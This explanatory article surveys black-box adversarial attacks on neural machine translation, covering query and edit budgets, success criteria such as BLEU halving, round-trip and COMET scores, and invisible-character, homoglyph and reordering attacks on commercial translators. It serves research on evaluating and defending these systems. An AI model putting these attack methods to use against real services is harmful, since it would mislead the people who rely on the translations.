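# Black-box attacks on machine translation: counting queries and edits as the cost of an attack

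## What is a black-box attack on a translation system?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Current systems mostly rely on neural machine translation (NMT), in which a neural network turns a source sentence into a target sentence token by token. These systems are good but still fail in odd places. In 2017 an accidental mistranslation by Facebook led to a wrongful arrest. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) recounts that the system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", apparently because it confused two words that differ by a single character. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters a source sentence, usually slightly, so that its translation goes wrong.

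An attack is a black-box attack when the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and works only from the translations it returns. The system under attack is called the "target system", while "target sentence" and "target language" refer to the output of any translation. Each translation requires a request to the system, and each edit takes the input sentence further from what its author wrote. Researchers therefore compare attacks by how often they succeed, how many translations they request and how much of the sentence they change.

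### From source tokens to a target sentence

An NMT system first cuts the source sentence into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. A lookup table replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. An encoder network combines the embeddings into an internal representation of the sentence, and a decoder network produces the translation from that representation. At each position, as Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, describe it, the decoder's output goes through a softmax, a function that yields one probability for every token in the target vocabulary. The probability of the token *y* at position *t* depends on the source sentence *x* and on the tokens already chosen:

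p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The system picks a token (the simplest rule is to take the most probable one), adds it to the translation, and repeats until it picks an end marker.

The system chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a small change in the source can do disproportionate damage. If the change makes the system choose a different token at one position, every later probability depends on the wrong word. Most small changes, though, shift the probabilities too little to alter the translation. Whether an attacker can detect that shift depends on their access to the system.

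### What the attacker can see

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and training data. For translation, the most useful part of that knowledge is the gradient. An attacker who has the model's weights can use it to estimate how much each possible edit would raise the model's error, without trying each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the best single-character replacement in a whole sentence from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

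They also measured how much access to gradients helps an attacker remove a chosen word from the English translation of a French sentence. When the attack succeeded, an attacker guided by gradients changed 1.9 characters on average, while one who picked edits at random changed 7.7. The gradient-guided attacker made about 2,300 queries to the model, and the random one about 8,900. These query counts appear to be totals for the test set of about 1,100 sentences, since that works out to roughly one query per changed character.

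A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients but can usually submit text and see the output. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which receive the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which receive only its final prediction. *SEP-Attack* (2026) and other work on text classifiers call these settings soft-label and hard-label. In translation, the scores would be the token probabilities. Suppose an edit cuts the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.5, but the model still chooses that word. An attacker who sees the probabilities knows that the edit is promising and can build on it. To an attacker who sees only the finished translation, the edit appears to have had no effect.

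Public translation services normally give only the finished translation. Google Cloud's *TranslateTextResponse*, the reference page for what its service returns, lists the translated text, the name of the model, the detected source language and the glossary settings, but no probabilities. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) explain in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* that a production model can embody millions of dollars of private data and engineering, and that companies keep it behind an interface to protect the system's integrity and their intellectual property. Probabilities would also help anyone who wanted to train a copy, and people who only want a translation don't need them.

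An attacker can partly make up for this by preparing the attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker fully controls, and then trying the results on the target system.

### What makes an example adversarial

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, ask that an adversarial example be "meaning-preserving on the source side, but meaning-destroying on the target side". They give the case of "he's very adversarial" changed to "he's very friendly", which fails this test because the translation should change when the meaning of the source does. Ebrahimi and colleagues allow a character change only if the result is not itself a word in the vocabulary, because a system given the German "nackt" (naked) in place of "Nacht" (night) is right to translate it differently.

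Requiring an adversarial example to preserve the exact meaning of the original sentence excludes some interesting failures. A slightly wider definition also allows edits that change the meaning in a known way, such as swapping a number or a name, as long as a correct translation would differ only by that swap and the system's translation goes wrong.

An untargeted attack tries to cause any bad translation, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one, usually by forcing a chosen word into the output. The difference matters because some errors are more harmful than others. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that "attack them" is a much worse mistranslation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle" would be. In one of their targeted attacks, a scrambled spelling of the German "Psychotherapeut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the translation. They also describe an intermediate case,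 the controlled attack, which only has to remove a word from the translation. This can still do harm, since removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Targeted attacks are far harder. The target vocabularies in those experiments had between 49,000 and 69,000 words, and at any given position most of them score far below the model's top choice. Even when the attack used gradients, the success rate for forcing the model to output its hundredth choice of word was less than a tenth of the rate for its second choice.

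### The attack loop

*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for attacks on language models, breaks an attack into a goal that defines success, constraints on which changes are acceptable, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that queries the model and picks among the proposals. Together, these parts form a loop.

Suppose an attacker wants a system to mistranslate "Save me it's over 100°F" into German. The attacker first submits the sentence unchanged and gets "Rette mich, es ist über 100°F", a correct translation that serves as the baseline. The attacker then changes "over" to "ovr" and submits the new sentence. If the German is the same as before, the damage is zero, so the attacker discards the change. Next, the attacker changes "100°F" in the original to "102°F" and gets "Rette mich, es ist über 22°C". The correct figure is about 39°C; 22°C is a comfortable room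 temperature. The attacker has met the goal, so they keep this change and stop.

The "ovr" step is made up for illustration, but the last step is real. Wallace and colleagues got that answer from Google's system in April 2020. They found the edit on an imitation of Google's model and then used it on Google's system, so they did not run this loop on Google's system itself.

Three quantities fall out of the example.

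- **Success.** The attack on this sentence worked, on the criterion that the temperature comes out wrong. Over many sentences, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked sentences for which a stated criterion is met.
- **Queries.** A query is one source text submitted to the target system for translation. The example used three, counting the baseline (not everyone does). A query budget is the largest number an attack may make for one sentence.
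- **Size of the edit.** The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Here it is one character, "0" to "2". Attackers may count in tokens or words instead. The abandoned "ovr" costs a query but adds nothing to the edit.

### Why queries and edits pull against each other

The example sentence has 23 characters. Replacing one of them with another letter or digit gives about 800 possible sentences, and replacing two gives more than 300,000. Probably only a handful of the 800 produce a serious error, and an attacker who sees only the system's output can't directly tell which. An attacker who changes only one character may therefore try hundreds of sentences that the system translates well before finding one that produces a serious error. If the attacker garbles half the words instead, the first attempt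 will very likely produce one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues made one random character edit in every word of their German test sentences, without any feedback from the model. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a translation's word sequences overlap with a reference translation, fell from about 32 on clean text to between 4 and 7, depending on the kind of edit. Edits this extensive can do severe damage without any queries to prepare them, but they leave a typo in every word.

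An attacker can use extra queries to make an edit smaller. If changing five words broke a translation, the attacker can restore them one at a time, using a query each time to check whether the translation still fails. Many attacks therefore limit both the number of edits and the number of queries. The attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), which is aimed at text classifiers, may replace at most 10% of the words and stops when it reaches its query limit. That limit is 200 when the attack supplies training examples, where speed matters, and 2,000 when it is used for evaluation, where thoroughness matters. For online translators, *Translate your gibberish* (Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2023) limits the search to 1,000 translations per service.

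How much the query limit hinders an attack depends on the attacker and the target. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge of black-box attacks, and reports that recent methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000. *SEP-Attack*, however, says that query-based attacks still need more queries than real applications are likely to permit.

### No label to flip

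Much of the thinking about adversarial attacks comes from classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label, for example from "spam" to "not spam". Translations have no such label, so success is harder to define. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) note in *Seq2Sick* that the number of possible outputs is almost infinite. This makes it extremely hard to force one particular output but easy to get any output other than the original. They did not test whether their method could merely change the output, because it could reach 100% without effort and the only word that changed might be "the" or "a". Instead, they required the new translation to share no words with the old one.

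Nearly all cases of interest fall between those two extremes, where success is a matter of degree. In the temperature example, the faulty German differs from a correct translation in one word out of six, so a score based on word overlap would show modest damage, even though a reader would conclude that nobody was in danger. The success rate therefore depends on how much damage the evaluator decides to count as success.

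The lack of a label does help the attacker in one respect. A classifier that returns only its label gives the same answer to every failed attempt, whereas a translator returns a whole sentence that the attacker can compare with the baseline to see which edits did slightly more harm. Output-only access to a translation system therefore gives the attacker more information than hard-label access to a classifier, even though neither reveals a probability.

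### Why people run such attacks

Some of this work is security testing. Wallace and colleagues observe that the public occasionally comes across an egregious mistranslation by chance, as when Google translated "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China, and that someone malicious could search for such errors systematically. They attacked production systems to find the weaknesses first. Other work is closer to engineers' fault-finding. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that industrial maintenance depends on knowing how and when these systems fail, and generates failures instead of collecting bad cases by hand.

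A newer motive is that the standard tests have become too easy. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English test sentences so that they are harder to translate. On the WMT25 test set, the average score for translations into Italian fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on COMET, an automatic measure of quality. When the same model was told to make the sentences harder but was not trained to do so, the score was 0.64.

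People who build test sets do not necessarily need edits to be small. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replace tokens in an existing sentence until it becomes hard to translate, without requiring it to keep its meaning. One news sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." This would be worthless as an attack on the original sentence, because almost none of its words remain, but a test set only needs the new sentence to be readable English that translation systems get wrong.

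## When does a changed translation count as a successful attack?

To report a success rate, an evaluator has to decide how much damage to the translation counts as a success. Researchers use several tests, and the same pair of translations can pass one and fail another.

In the formulas below, x is the original source sentence and x′ is the changed one. The target system translates them as y and y′. A reference translation r is a correct translation of x, usually made by a person. The function s(a, b) scores how similar the texts a and b are. It is normally BLEU or chrF, a related score that matches runs of characters instead of words and so gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending.

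### Halving the score

Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, call an attack successful if it cuts the BLEU score by more than half:

BLEU(y′, r) < ½ · BLEU(y, r)

They also report the relative decrease, which is the fraction of the original score that the attack removes:

RD = (s(y, r) − s(y′, r)) / s(y, r)

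This is RDBLEU when s is BLEU and RDchrF when s is chrF, so an attack meets the halving rule when RDBLEU is above 0.5. Michel and colleagues set the value to zero when the changed sentence gets a better translation than the original, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

They prefer a relative measure because some languages are easier to translate than others. One of their models scored 57.5 chrF from French into English and 45.7 from Czech, and the same attack removed about a quarter of each score. That is roughly 15 points for French and 12 for Czech, so measuring the loss in points would make the French system look more fragile only because it started with a higher score. A relative measure, however, can make poor translations look fragile. A translation that starts at 8 BLEU counts as broken after losing just over 4 points, though it was probably useless already.

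The same average relative decrease can correspond to different success rates. If every sentence loses exactly half its score, the average is 0.5 and no attack meets the halving rule. The average is also 0.5 if half the sentences lose their whole score and the rest lose nothing, but then the success rate is 50%.

The choice between BLEU and chrF affects how damaging an attack appears. The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues removed 68% of the BLEU score of an English-French system but only 26% of its chrF, because one wrong word breaks every run of words that contains it but comparatively few runs of characters. The choice can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On English to German, they compared two older attacks, kNN, which replaces words with their nearest neighbours among the model's embeddings, and an untargeted version of Seq2Sick. kNN did more damage in BLEU (0.41 against 0.31)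 but less in chrF (0.17 against 0.21).

Human ratings give some reason to prefer chrF. Michel and colleagues had people rate how similar in meaning the two sentences were in 1,200 English pairs. Each pair consisted of a reference and a system's translation, and most of the translations were of attacked sentences. The ratings correlated more strongly with chrF (0.50) than with BLEU (0.36), but even chrF accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

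### Moving the threshold

Requiring the BLEU score to fall by at least half is an arbitrary choice, and the threshold strongly affects the success rate. Sadrizadeh and colleagues plotted their success rate at several thresholds. Their white-box attack on the English-French system succeeded on about 72% of sentences under the halving rule, but with the same settings, more than 90% of the adversarial examples lost over 30% of their BLEU score. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% would therefore raise the success rate by about 18 points with the same edits. That is more than the gap of about 10 points between the black-box version of their attack (66%) and its closest rival (56%) on English to French.

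Their curves also show the effect of a second setting, the weight the attack gives to keeping the changed sentence close in meaning to the original. The success rate falls as this weight rises. A high success rate can therefore come from a lenient threshold or from an attack that was free to change the meaning, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

An evaluator can also derive the threshold from data. The 2025 paper *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* does this for attacks that try to force a particular message into the translation of spoken audio. It used ChatGPT to write six paraphrases of each target message, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself" for "shame on you", and measured how similar each was to the original wording. The lowest similarity became the threshold, so an attack succeeds if the translation is at least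 that similar to the target message. This bases the threshold on wording that a reader would recognise as having the same meaning, but it works only when the attacker has a specific target message.

### Weighing the damage against the edit

The halving rule takes no account of the source. An attacker who replaces the whole sentence with a different one will nearly always pass. Michel and colleagues therefore add up how much of the source survives and how much of the translation is lost, and count the attack as a success if the total exceeds 1:

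S = s(x, x′) + RD > 1

Subtracting s(x, x′) from both sides gives

RD > 1 − s(x, x′)

so the translation has to lose a larger share than the source did. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, it's easy to work out what passes. An unchanged sentence has a source similarity of 1 and no damage, so S is exactly 1 and the attack fails. A source with nothing left in common with the original scores 0, and would need a loss of more than 100%, so it always fails too. If half the source similarity survives, the translation has to lose more than half its score, as in the halving rule. If 90% survives, a loss of just over 10% is enough.

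As that last case shows, the criterion can count very small changes in the translation as successes. A one-letter typo in a long sentence may leave the source similarity at 0.98, so a 3% loss in the translation's similarity is a success, even if only an article changed. The test compares proportional losses and does not measure whether a reader would be misled.

One of their French examples passes easily. The attack swapped or repeated letters in three words of a sentence about filing more lawsuits, and the English translation became ".. de plus." The source kept 0.81 of its chrF and the translation lost 0.84 of its own, so S was 1.65. In an example they list as a failure, "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The sentence is so short that scrambling two words lowered the source similarity to 0.54, and S was no higher because the measured damage was zero. Yet the translation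 lost the month, going from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The reference was "This is from July, 1969.", and matching its "is" apparently raised the new translation's score enough to offset the missing month.

The criterion changes which attack looks best. On the French-English model, an attack that could substitute any word removed 25.6% of the chrF, slightly more than the 23.6% removed by an attack that only scrambled letters within words. But its source similarity was 0.74, compared with 0.87 for letter scrambling. Adding source similarity to the fraction of chrF removed gives just under 1.00 for word substitution and about 1.10 for letter scrambling, so only letter scrambling succeeds on average. The researchers recommend reporting both parts and using the sum only where a single number is needed. As a rough guide to the source score, they found that 90% of the French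 pairs that people rated as essentially equal in meaning had a chrF above 78 out of 100.

### When the reference no longer fits

All the criteria so far compare y′ with r, but r is a translation of x. When a word in the source changes, the correct translation may change too. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a Chinese example. In the original sentence, a conference chairperson says that high and new technologies have promoted the development of countries in Asia, Europe and America. The attack replaced "high and new technologies" with a word for high-level leadership, and "development" with "growth". The system accordingly wrote that "the high-level leadership has promoted the growth" of Asian and European countries. It left out America, as it had before the attack.

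The translation reflected the change, yet its BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86. This relative decrease of 0.93 far exceeds the halving rule's threshold. Taking the size of the edit into account doesn't fix the problem. The BLEU score between the two Chinese sentences was 61.34, so the total is 0.61 + 0.93 = 1.54, which counts as a clear success even though the attack achieved very little. The new translation scored 49.83 against the system's own earlier one, so much of the drop came from using the old reference.

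In a second version of the attack, the changed source mentioned the chairperson of a convention, and the system translated this as the chairman of the standing committee of the NPC, China's national legislature. This is a real error, since the source didn't mention that committee. A score against the old reference can't distinguish this case from the harmless one.

The reference problem can also hide translation errors. In October 2020 a user reported that Google gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". Because the translation did not change, its score against the old reference did not change, and the relative decrease is zero. Both the halving rule and the sum would record a failed attack, even though the translation now means the opposite of the edited sentence.

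### Translating there and back

An evaluator would ideally write a new reference for every changed sentence, but an attack may try thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues instead translate the output back into the source language and compare it with the sentence that went in. Write f for the target system and g for a second model that translates in the opposite direction. The reconstructed sentences are

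x̂ = g(f(x)) and x̂′ = g(f(x′))

and the adversarial effect is the drop in reconstruction quality:

E(x, x′) = s(x, x̂) − s(x′, x̂′)

The method compares each sentence with its own reconstruction, so a translation is not penalized for reflecting a change in the source. In the election example, translating the Chinese text back would produce a sentence in which Biden won, which no longer matches a source in which he lost.

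Their full definition has four conditions. The edit must be small, the original translation must score reasonably well against its reference, round-trip translation must preserve the original sentence, and E must reach a threshold α between 0 and 1. The reference is used only for the original sentence, where it is still valid. Requiring a decent original translation also excludes sentences that were already translated badly.

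Over N sentences, they report the Mean Decrease (MD) and the Mean Percentage Decrease (MPD), with BLEU as the similarity score:

MD = (1/N) Σ Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = s(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ) − s(xᵢ′, x̂ᵢ′)

MPD = (1/N) Σ Dᵢ / s(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ)

If the original reconstruction scores zero, the sentence counts as zero in both sums.

The two measures can give quite different impressions. The researchers' word-replacement attack, WSLS, changed 20% of the words in Chinese test sentences. MD was 43.5 points on an older recurrent network and 57.5 on a Transformer, the architecture that replaced it. The Transformer's MD was higher largely because its reconstructions started at 62.1 BLEU, compared with 47.3 for the recurrent network. Both systems lost nearly all of their starting score, with MPDs of 95.6% and 93.9%.

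Round-trip scores don't suit attacks that use typos, because they would penalise a system for translating a misspelled word correctly. The back-translation would contain the correct spelling, which doesn't match the misspelled source, so E would rise. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing words only with other real words.

### Errors on the way back

A round trip involves two translations, and the error may be in the second. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "huge" is changed to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The target system translates the new sentence well, but the backward model garbles the translation back into Chinese. E is therefore large, and the error is wrongly attributed to the target system.

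Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by fine-tuning their backward model on the test sets, which brought it to about 83 BLEU from English into Chinese, but Lai and colleagues found that the problem remained. The fine-tuning may even have made it worse, because the model was fine-tuned on the original sentences but not the changed ones. It would therefore tend to reconstruct the originals unusually well and exaggerate the drop. The attack also chooses edits by their effect on E, which rises whether an edit causes errors in the backward model or in the target system.

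The remedy that Lai and colleagues propose is a second round trip, which starts from the target language. They write both drops as fractions:

d_src = (s(x, x̂) − s(x′, x̂′)) / s(x, x̂)

d_tgt = (s(r, r̂) − s(y′, ŷ′)) / s(r, r̂)

Here r̂ = f(g(r)) and ŷ′ = f(g(y′)), so the reference and the suspect translation each go into the source language and back. An example counts as authentic if d_src > β and d_tgt < γ. A large d_src shows that something went wrong on the first round trip. A small d_tgt shows that the backward model preserves y′, so the target system is the likely source of the error. The test requires one more translation by the target system for each candidate.

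On training sentences, the extra condition removed 23% of the examples that had passed the single round trip for Chinese-to-English translation, 12.5% for English-to-German and 10.5% for English-to-French. These figures also depend on the threshold β. For Chinese, the researchers set β at 0.01, so a loss of just over 1% was enough, and 99% of the candidate sentences passed the single round trip. For German, they set β at 0.5, and 46% passed.

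The filter removes some real attacks. Lai and colleagues list three ways to get a large d_src: the target system fails, both models fail, or only the backward model fails. They count the first two as real attacks. But when both models fail, d_tgt is usually large too, so the filter removes the example. Badly garbled output is probably hard to translate back, so the filter may discard some of the most damaging attacks. The researchers also mention a related loss, when the target system makes its mistake on the final step of the second round trip, but they expect it to affect only a few examples.

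As evidence that the filter picks stronger attacks, they report that translations of the filtered examples averaged 8.0 BLEU at the strictest setting, compared with 11.2 without the filter. But that setting, γ = −10, requires the round-trip BLEU of y′ to be more than eleven times that of the reference. BLEU cannot exceed 100, so the reference must have scored below about 9. The setting therefore selects sentences whose references the two models handled badly before any attack, which could explain part of the lower score.

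### Learned quality metrics

Recent work mostly gets around the reference problem with a learned metric. COMET is a neural network trained to predict the ratings that people gave to translations. One version takes the source, the translation and a reference, and another leaves out the reference. xCOMET is a later member of the family that can also run without one. If Q is such a reference-free score, the damage is simply

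Q(x, y) − Q(x′, y′)

with no old reference and no backward model. Kalikman and colleagues chose xCOMET and a similar metric, MetricX, precisely because their altered texts had no references, which ruled out BLEU. Zogaj and colleagues used a reference-free COMET both to train their rewriting model and to measure the result. Both groups report the average fall in the score, and neither turns it into a success rate.

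If the same metric is used both to guide an attack and to judge its success, the attack can score well without making the translations worse. Zogaj and colleagues also trained a rewriter against Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how hard it will be to translate. That rewriter got the best Sentinel result, but the translations of its sentences scored slightly higher on COMET than those of the originals (0.66 against 0.63). When training of the COMET rewriter went on for too long, its rewrites degenerated into repetition, and the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times. The scores still mostly moved in the desired direction.

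Ten native German speakers rated translations into German, a language not used in training, for the version the researchers kept. The average rating fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, so the translations did get worse. Less natural English might explain part of the drop, but the ratings for naturalness fell by only 7 points.

In the human check by Kalikman and colleagues, a lower xCOMET score did not always come with a lower human rating. Paraphrasing the test sentences lowered xCOMET from 0.93 to 0.88, but people rated the translations 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the originals. When a language model was asked to swap two words, the xCOMET score was 0.86 and the human rating was 3.9. One of the researchers' own methods had the same xCOMET score but a human rating of 3.5. These ratings are not conclusive, because they cover only 25 texts and one translation system, with margins of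 about 0.3. They do suggest that readers may not notice a drop of about 0.05 in xCOMET.

One possible reason is that these scores depend on the source sentence as well as the translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET empty translations, which should all score zero. The scores were well above zero and varied widely with the source. An attack changes the source, so some of the measured damage may come from the changed source rather than its translation.

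Empty output also shows how badly a threshold chosen for BLEU can work for COMET. The reference-free version of COMET gave a real German-to-English system an average score of 0.794 and a file of blank lines 0.537. An attack that made the system return nothing would lower its score by only about a third, so it would fail a rule that requires the score to halve. xCOMET scores can be even higher, and *Remedy-R* (2025) reports averages of 74% for empty translations and 82% for copies of the source.

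Output in the wrong language can also leave the score almost unchanged. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted Russian translations where Ukrainian was wanted, even the version of COMET that uses a reference gave them 0.807, against 0.832 for the correct language. The software version also affects the score. The same English-Chinese translations scored 0.911 with an outdated release and 0.862 with a current one.

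Other users of these metrics add a second one as a check. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of how language models revise translations, treats reference-free xCOMET as a proxy from a single family of metrics and repeats one of its main comparisons using MetricX. Both metrics are learned from data, so they may miss the same errors. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty output and for output in the wrong language, and running BLEU or chrF alongside to catch malformed text. These checks matter more for attacks than for ordinary evaluation, because a blank or wrong-language translation is one of the clearest successes an attacker can have.

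## What does edit distance measure, and what does it miss?

Researchers usually state the size of an attack's edit as an edit distance. A program can compute it exactly from the original and changed source texts, without a model or a human rater, so it is easy to use as a limit on an attack. But it only counts changed symbols. It doesn't measure how much the edit changes the sentence's meaning or appearance, which matter to a reader.

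### Computing the distance

To find the Levenshtein distance between two texts *a* and *b*, a program works out the distances between longer and longer beginnings of them. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* characters of *a* and the first *j* characters of *b*. Turning an empty text into *j* characters takes *j* insertions, and emptying a text of *i* characters takes *i* deletions:

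D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

Every other value is the smallest of three options:

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

The first option deletes a character of *a* and the second inserts a character of *b*. The third pairs the two current characters, where c is 0 if they match and 1 if one must replace the other.

Suppose an attacker misspells "over" as "oevr". The rows below stand for the letters of "over" and the columns for those of "oevr".

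| | (empty) | o | e | v | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **o** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **v** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **e** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **r** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "v" and column "v" compares "ov" with "oev". The cell above it gives 2 + 1 = 3, the cell to its left gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the diagonal neighbour gives 1 + 0 = 1 because the letters match. The cell's value is the smallest of these, 1, which corresponds to inserting an "e". The bottom right cell holds the distance between the whole words, which is 2.

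Levenshtein distance has no operation for swapping two neighbouring letters, so it counts a swap as two edits, though a typist would probably call it one mistake. A variant called Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts the swap as one edit, so an attack that scrambles letters can look half as large under the variant.

### Characters, words and tokens

The same calculation works on whole words, but it can give very different results. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh and colleagues attack a 15-word English sentence that begins "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". They change "Oregon" to "Quebec", and the French translation then leaves out the statement that anyone is the most eager. This is one word edit but five character edits, because the two six-letter names share only the "e" in third place.

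Attacks with equal word distances can also have different character distances. Michel and colleagues attacked a French sentence about wanting to build muscle "aussi rapidement" (this fast). An attack free to use any word replaced "aussi" with "etc", kNN replaced it with the misspelling "plsu", and letter scrambling turned it into "asusi". Each changed one word, but the character distances are 5, 4 and 2. All three attacks could change up to three words per sentence, so that limit can't explain why letter scrambling kept the source much closer to the original.

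Long sentences offer more places to edit, so researchers often divide by length. The word substitution rate is the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the sentence, which is 1/15, or about 7%, for Oregon and Quebec. The token error rate (TER) does the same with the tokens that the translation model reads:

TER = 100 × changed source tokens / all source tokens

Abbreviating token error rate as TER is confusing, because in most work on machine translation TER means translation edit rate. That measure compares a system's output with a reference translation and counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves of word groups needed to make them match. An attacker wants a low token error rate, meaning few changes to the source, and a high translation edit rate, meaning large changes to the translation.

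The number of token edits also depends on how a model's tokenizer splits words. A common word such as "over" is usually a single token, but "ovr" may be split into "o" and "vr". Deleting one letter then counts as two token edits, a substitution and an insertion.

Counting edits in tokens, which can be pieces of words, can also make an attack look smaller. The kNN attack turned the Oregon sentence into one that starts "Theve eager is Oregon, C aren enlisting" and later contains "theau's biggest experiment". It appears to have replaced four tokens: "most" with "ve", "which" with "C", "is" with "aren" and "country" with "au". Since "ve" and "au" attach to the word before them, they also changed "The" and "the", so the word distance is six. Sadrizadeh and colleagues convert each attacked sentence to text and split it into tokens again before calculating their results, because the second split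 may differ from the tokens the attack produced.

Their results suggest how much the measured size of an edit depends on the tokenizer. They used Seq2Sick to alter English sentences to attack one translation model, Marian, and then tried the same sentences on another, mBART50. For translation into French, the reported token error rate was 14.0% on Marian and 21.1% on mBART50. For sentences from the kNN attack, it was 19.2% and 22.6%. Each attack's average source similarity stayed the same, so the rates probably differ because the two models split the same text into different tokens. Seq2Sick's edits were clearly smaller than kNN's when counted in Marian's tokens, but only slightly smaller when counted in mBART50's.

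### One word can reverse the meaning

In the election sentence that Google mistranslated, changing "win" to "lost" counts as one word edit, and so does changing "win" to "won", which only corrects the grammar. Counting character edits happens to separate these two cases (four edits against one), but it is no more reliable in general. One character edit turns "The drug is now approved" into "The drug is not approved".

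Reversals of this kind are a particular risk for attacks that look for similar words. Zhang and colleagues point out that antonyms, as well as synonyms, can be neighbours in an embedding space. Embeddings are learned from context, and people use "win" and "lost" in much the same contexts. Some attacks therefore use embeddings that have been trained further to push antonyms apart.

This doesn't always work. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examine TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that uses such adjusted embeddings to swap words for synonyms. It changed "hardly memorable" in a film review to "just memorable", which switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. They also use a line of Shakespeare to show that more edits can preserve meaning better than fewer. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day"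 takes four character edits and alters the meaning. Writing "conpp$haaare" for "compare", "5umm3r's" for "summer's" and a lowercase "i" for "I" takes nine, but most readers could still work out the line.

Edit distance doesn't measure whether an edit changed the meaning, which an evaluator has to know to decide what a correct translation would be.

### Visible typos and invisible characters

A typo is about the smallest edit by character count, but a reader may notice it at once. Zhang and colleagues restrict their attack to real words partly because spell checkers easily correct misspellings. But Michel and colleagues consider letter swaps inside a word a good way to preserve meaning, since people can still read the word easily. Whether a visible error matters depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that the same sentence might go unnoticed in a small child's homework but look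 suspicious in an academic paper. People who download a pirated book may know that someone altered the text and not mind, as long as they can read it.

Other edits change the string without changing what appears on the screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters with no width. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 that an attacker could insert into text, and reports that phishers used such characters in 2018 to get malicious links past Microsoft Office 365's filters.

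Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four ways to exploit the gap between the stored text and the displayed text:

- **Invisible characters** go between or inside words. The model may read each one as an unknown token, or split the word around it.
- **Look-alikes** (homoglyphs) replace a letter with one from another script. When the researchers replaced the Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, Google's English-Russian system returned the Russian for "father".
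- **Reorderings** use the control characters that let Arabic and English share a line. In one example a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits run 4321, and so do the digits in the French translation.
- **Deletions** add a character followed by a backspace, so that the display shows neither. These are harder to use in practice, because most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard.

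The researchers allowed between zero and five of these changes per sentence. In their implementation, an invisible character or a look-alike injects one character, a character with its backspace injects two, and a reordering injects ten. Five changes can therefore inject anywhere from 5 to 50 characters, yet the reader sees little or no difference in every case.

The attack used differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients, to decide where to put the changes. The search starts with a random set of candidates (32 in the main experiments) and combines them over up to ten rounds. A new candidate replaces an old one if it does at least as much damage. The measure of damage was itself a Levenshtein distance, between the translations of the original and changed sentences.

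They attacked 500 English sentences on an open-source English-French Transformer. All four kinds of change lowered BLEU, and larger budgets lowered it further. They report that, across all the language tasks they tested, one change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and three could functionally break most models. They also attacked Google's and Microsoft's translation services, but the cost limited them to 20 sentences and at most three rounds of search. Sentences prepared against either service also lowered the other's scores. TextAttack now includes the method as a ready-made attack with a goal for translation.

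These attacks work only if the system passes the odd characters on to the model. As a defence, Boucher and colleagues turned each input into an image and read it back with optical character recognition. This stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks on the English-French model and most of the look-alike attacks, but it lowered BLEU on ordinary text by 6.2%. An evaluator could also measure an edit by comparing images of the two sentences instead of the stored strings.

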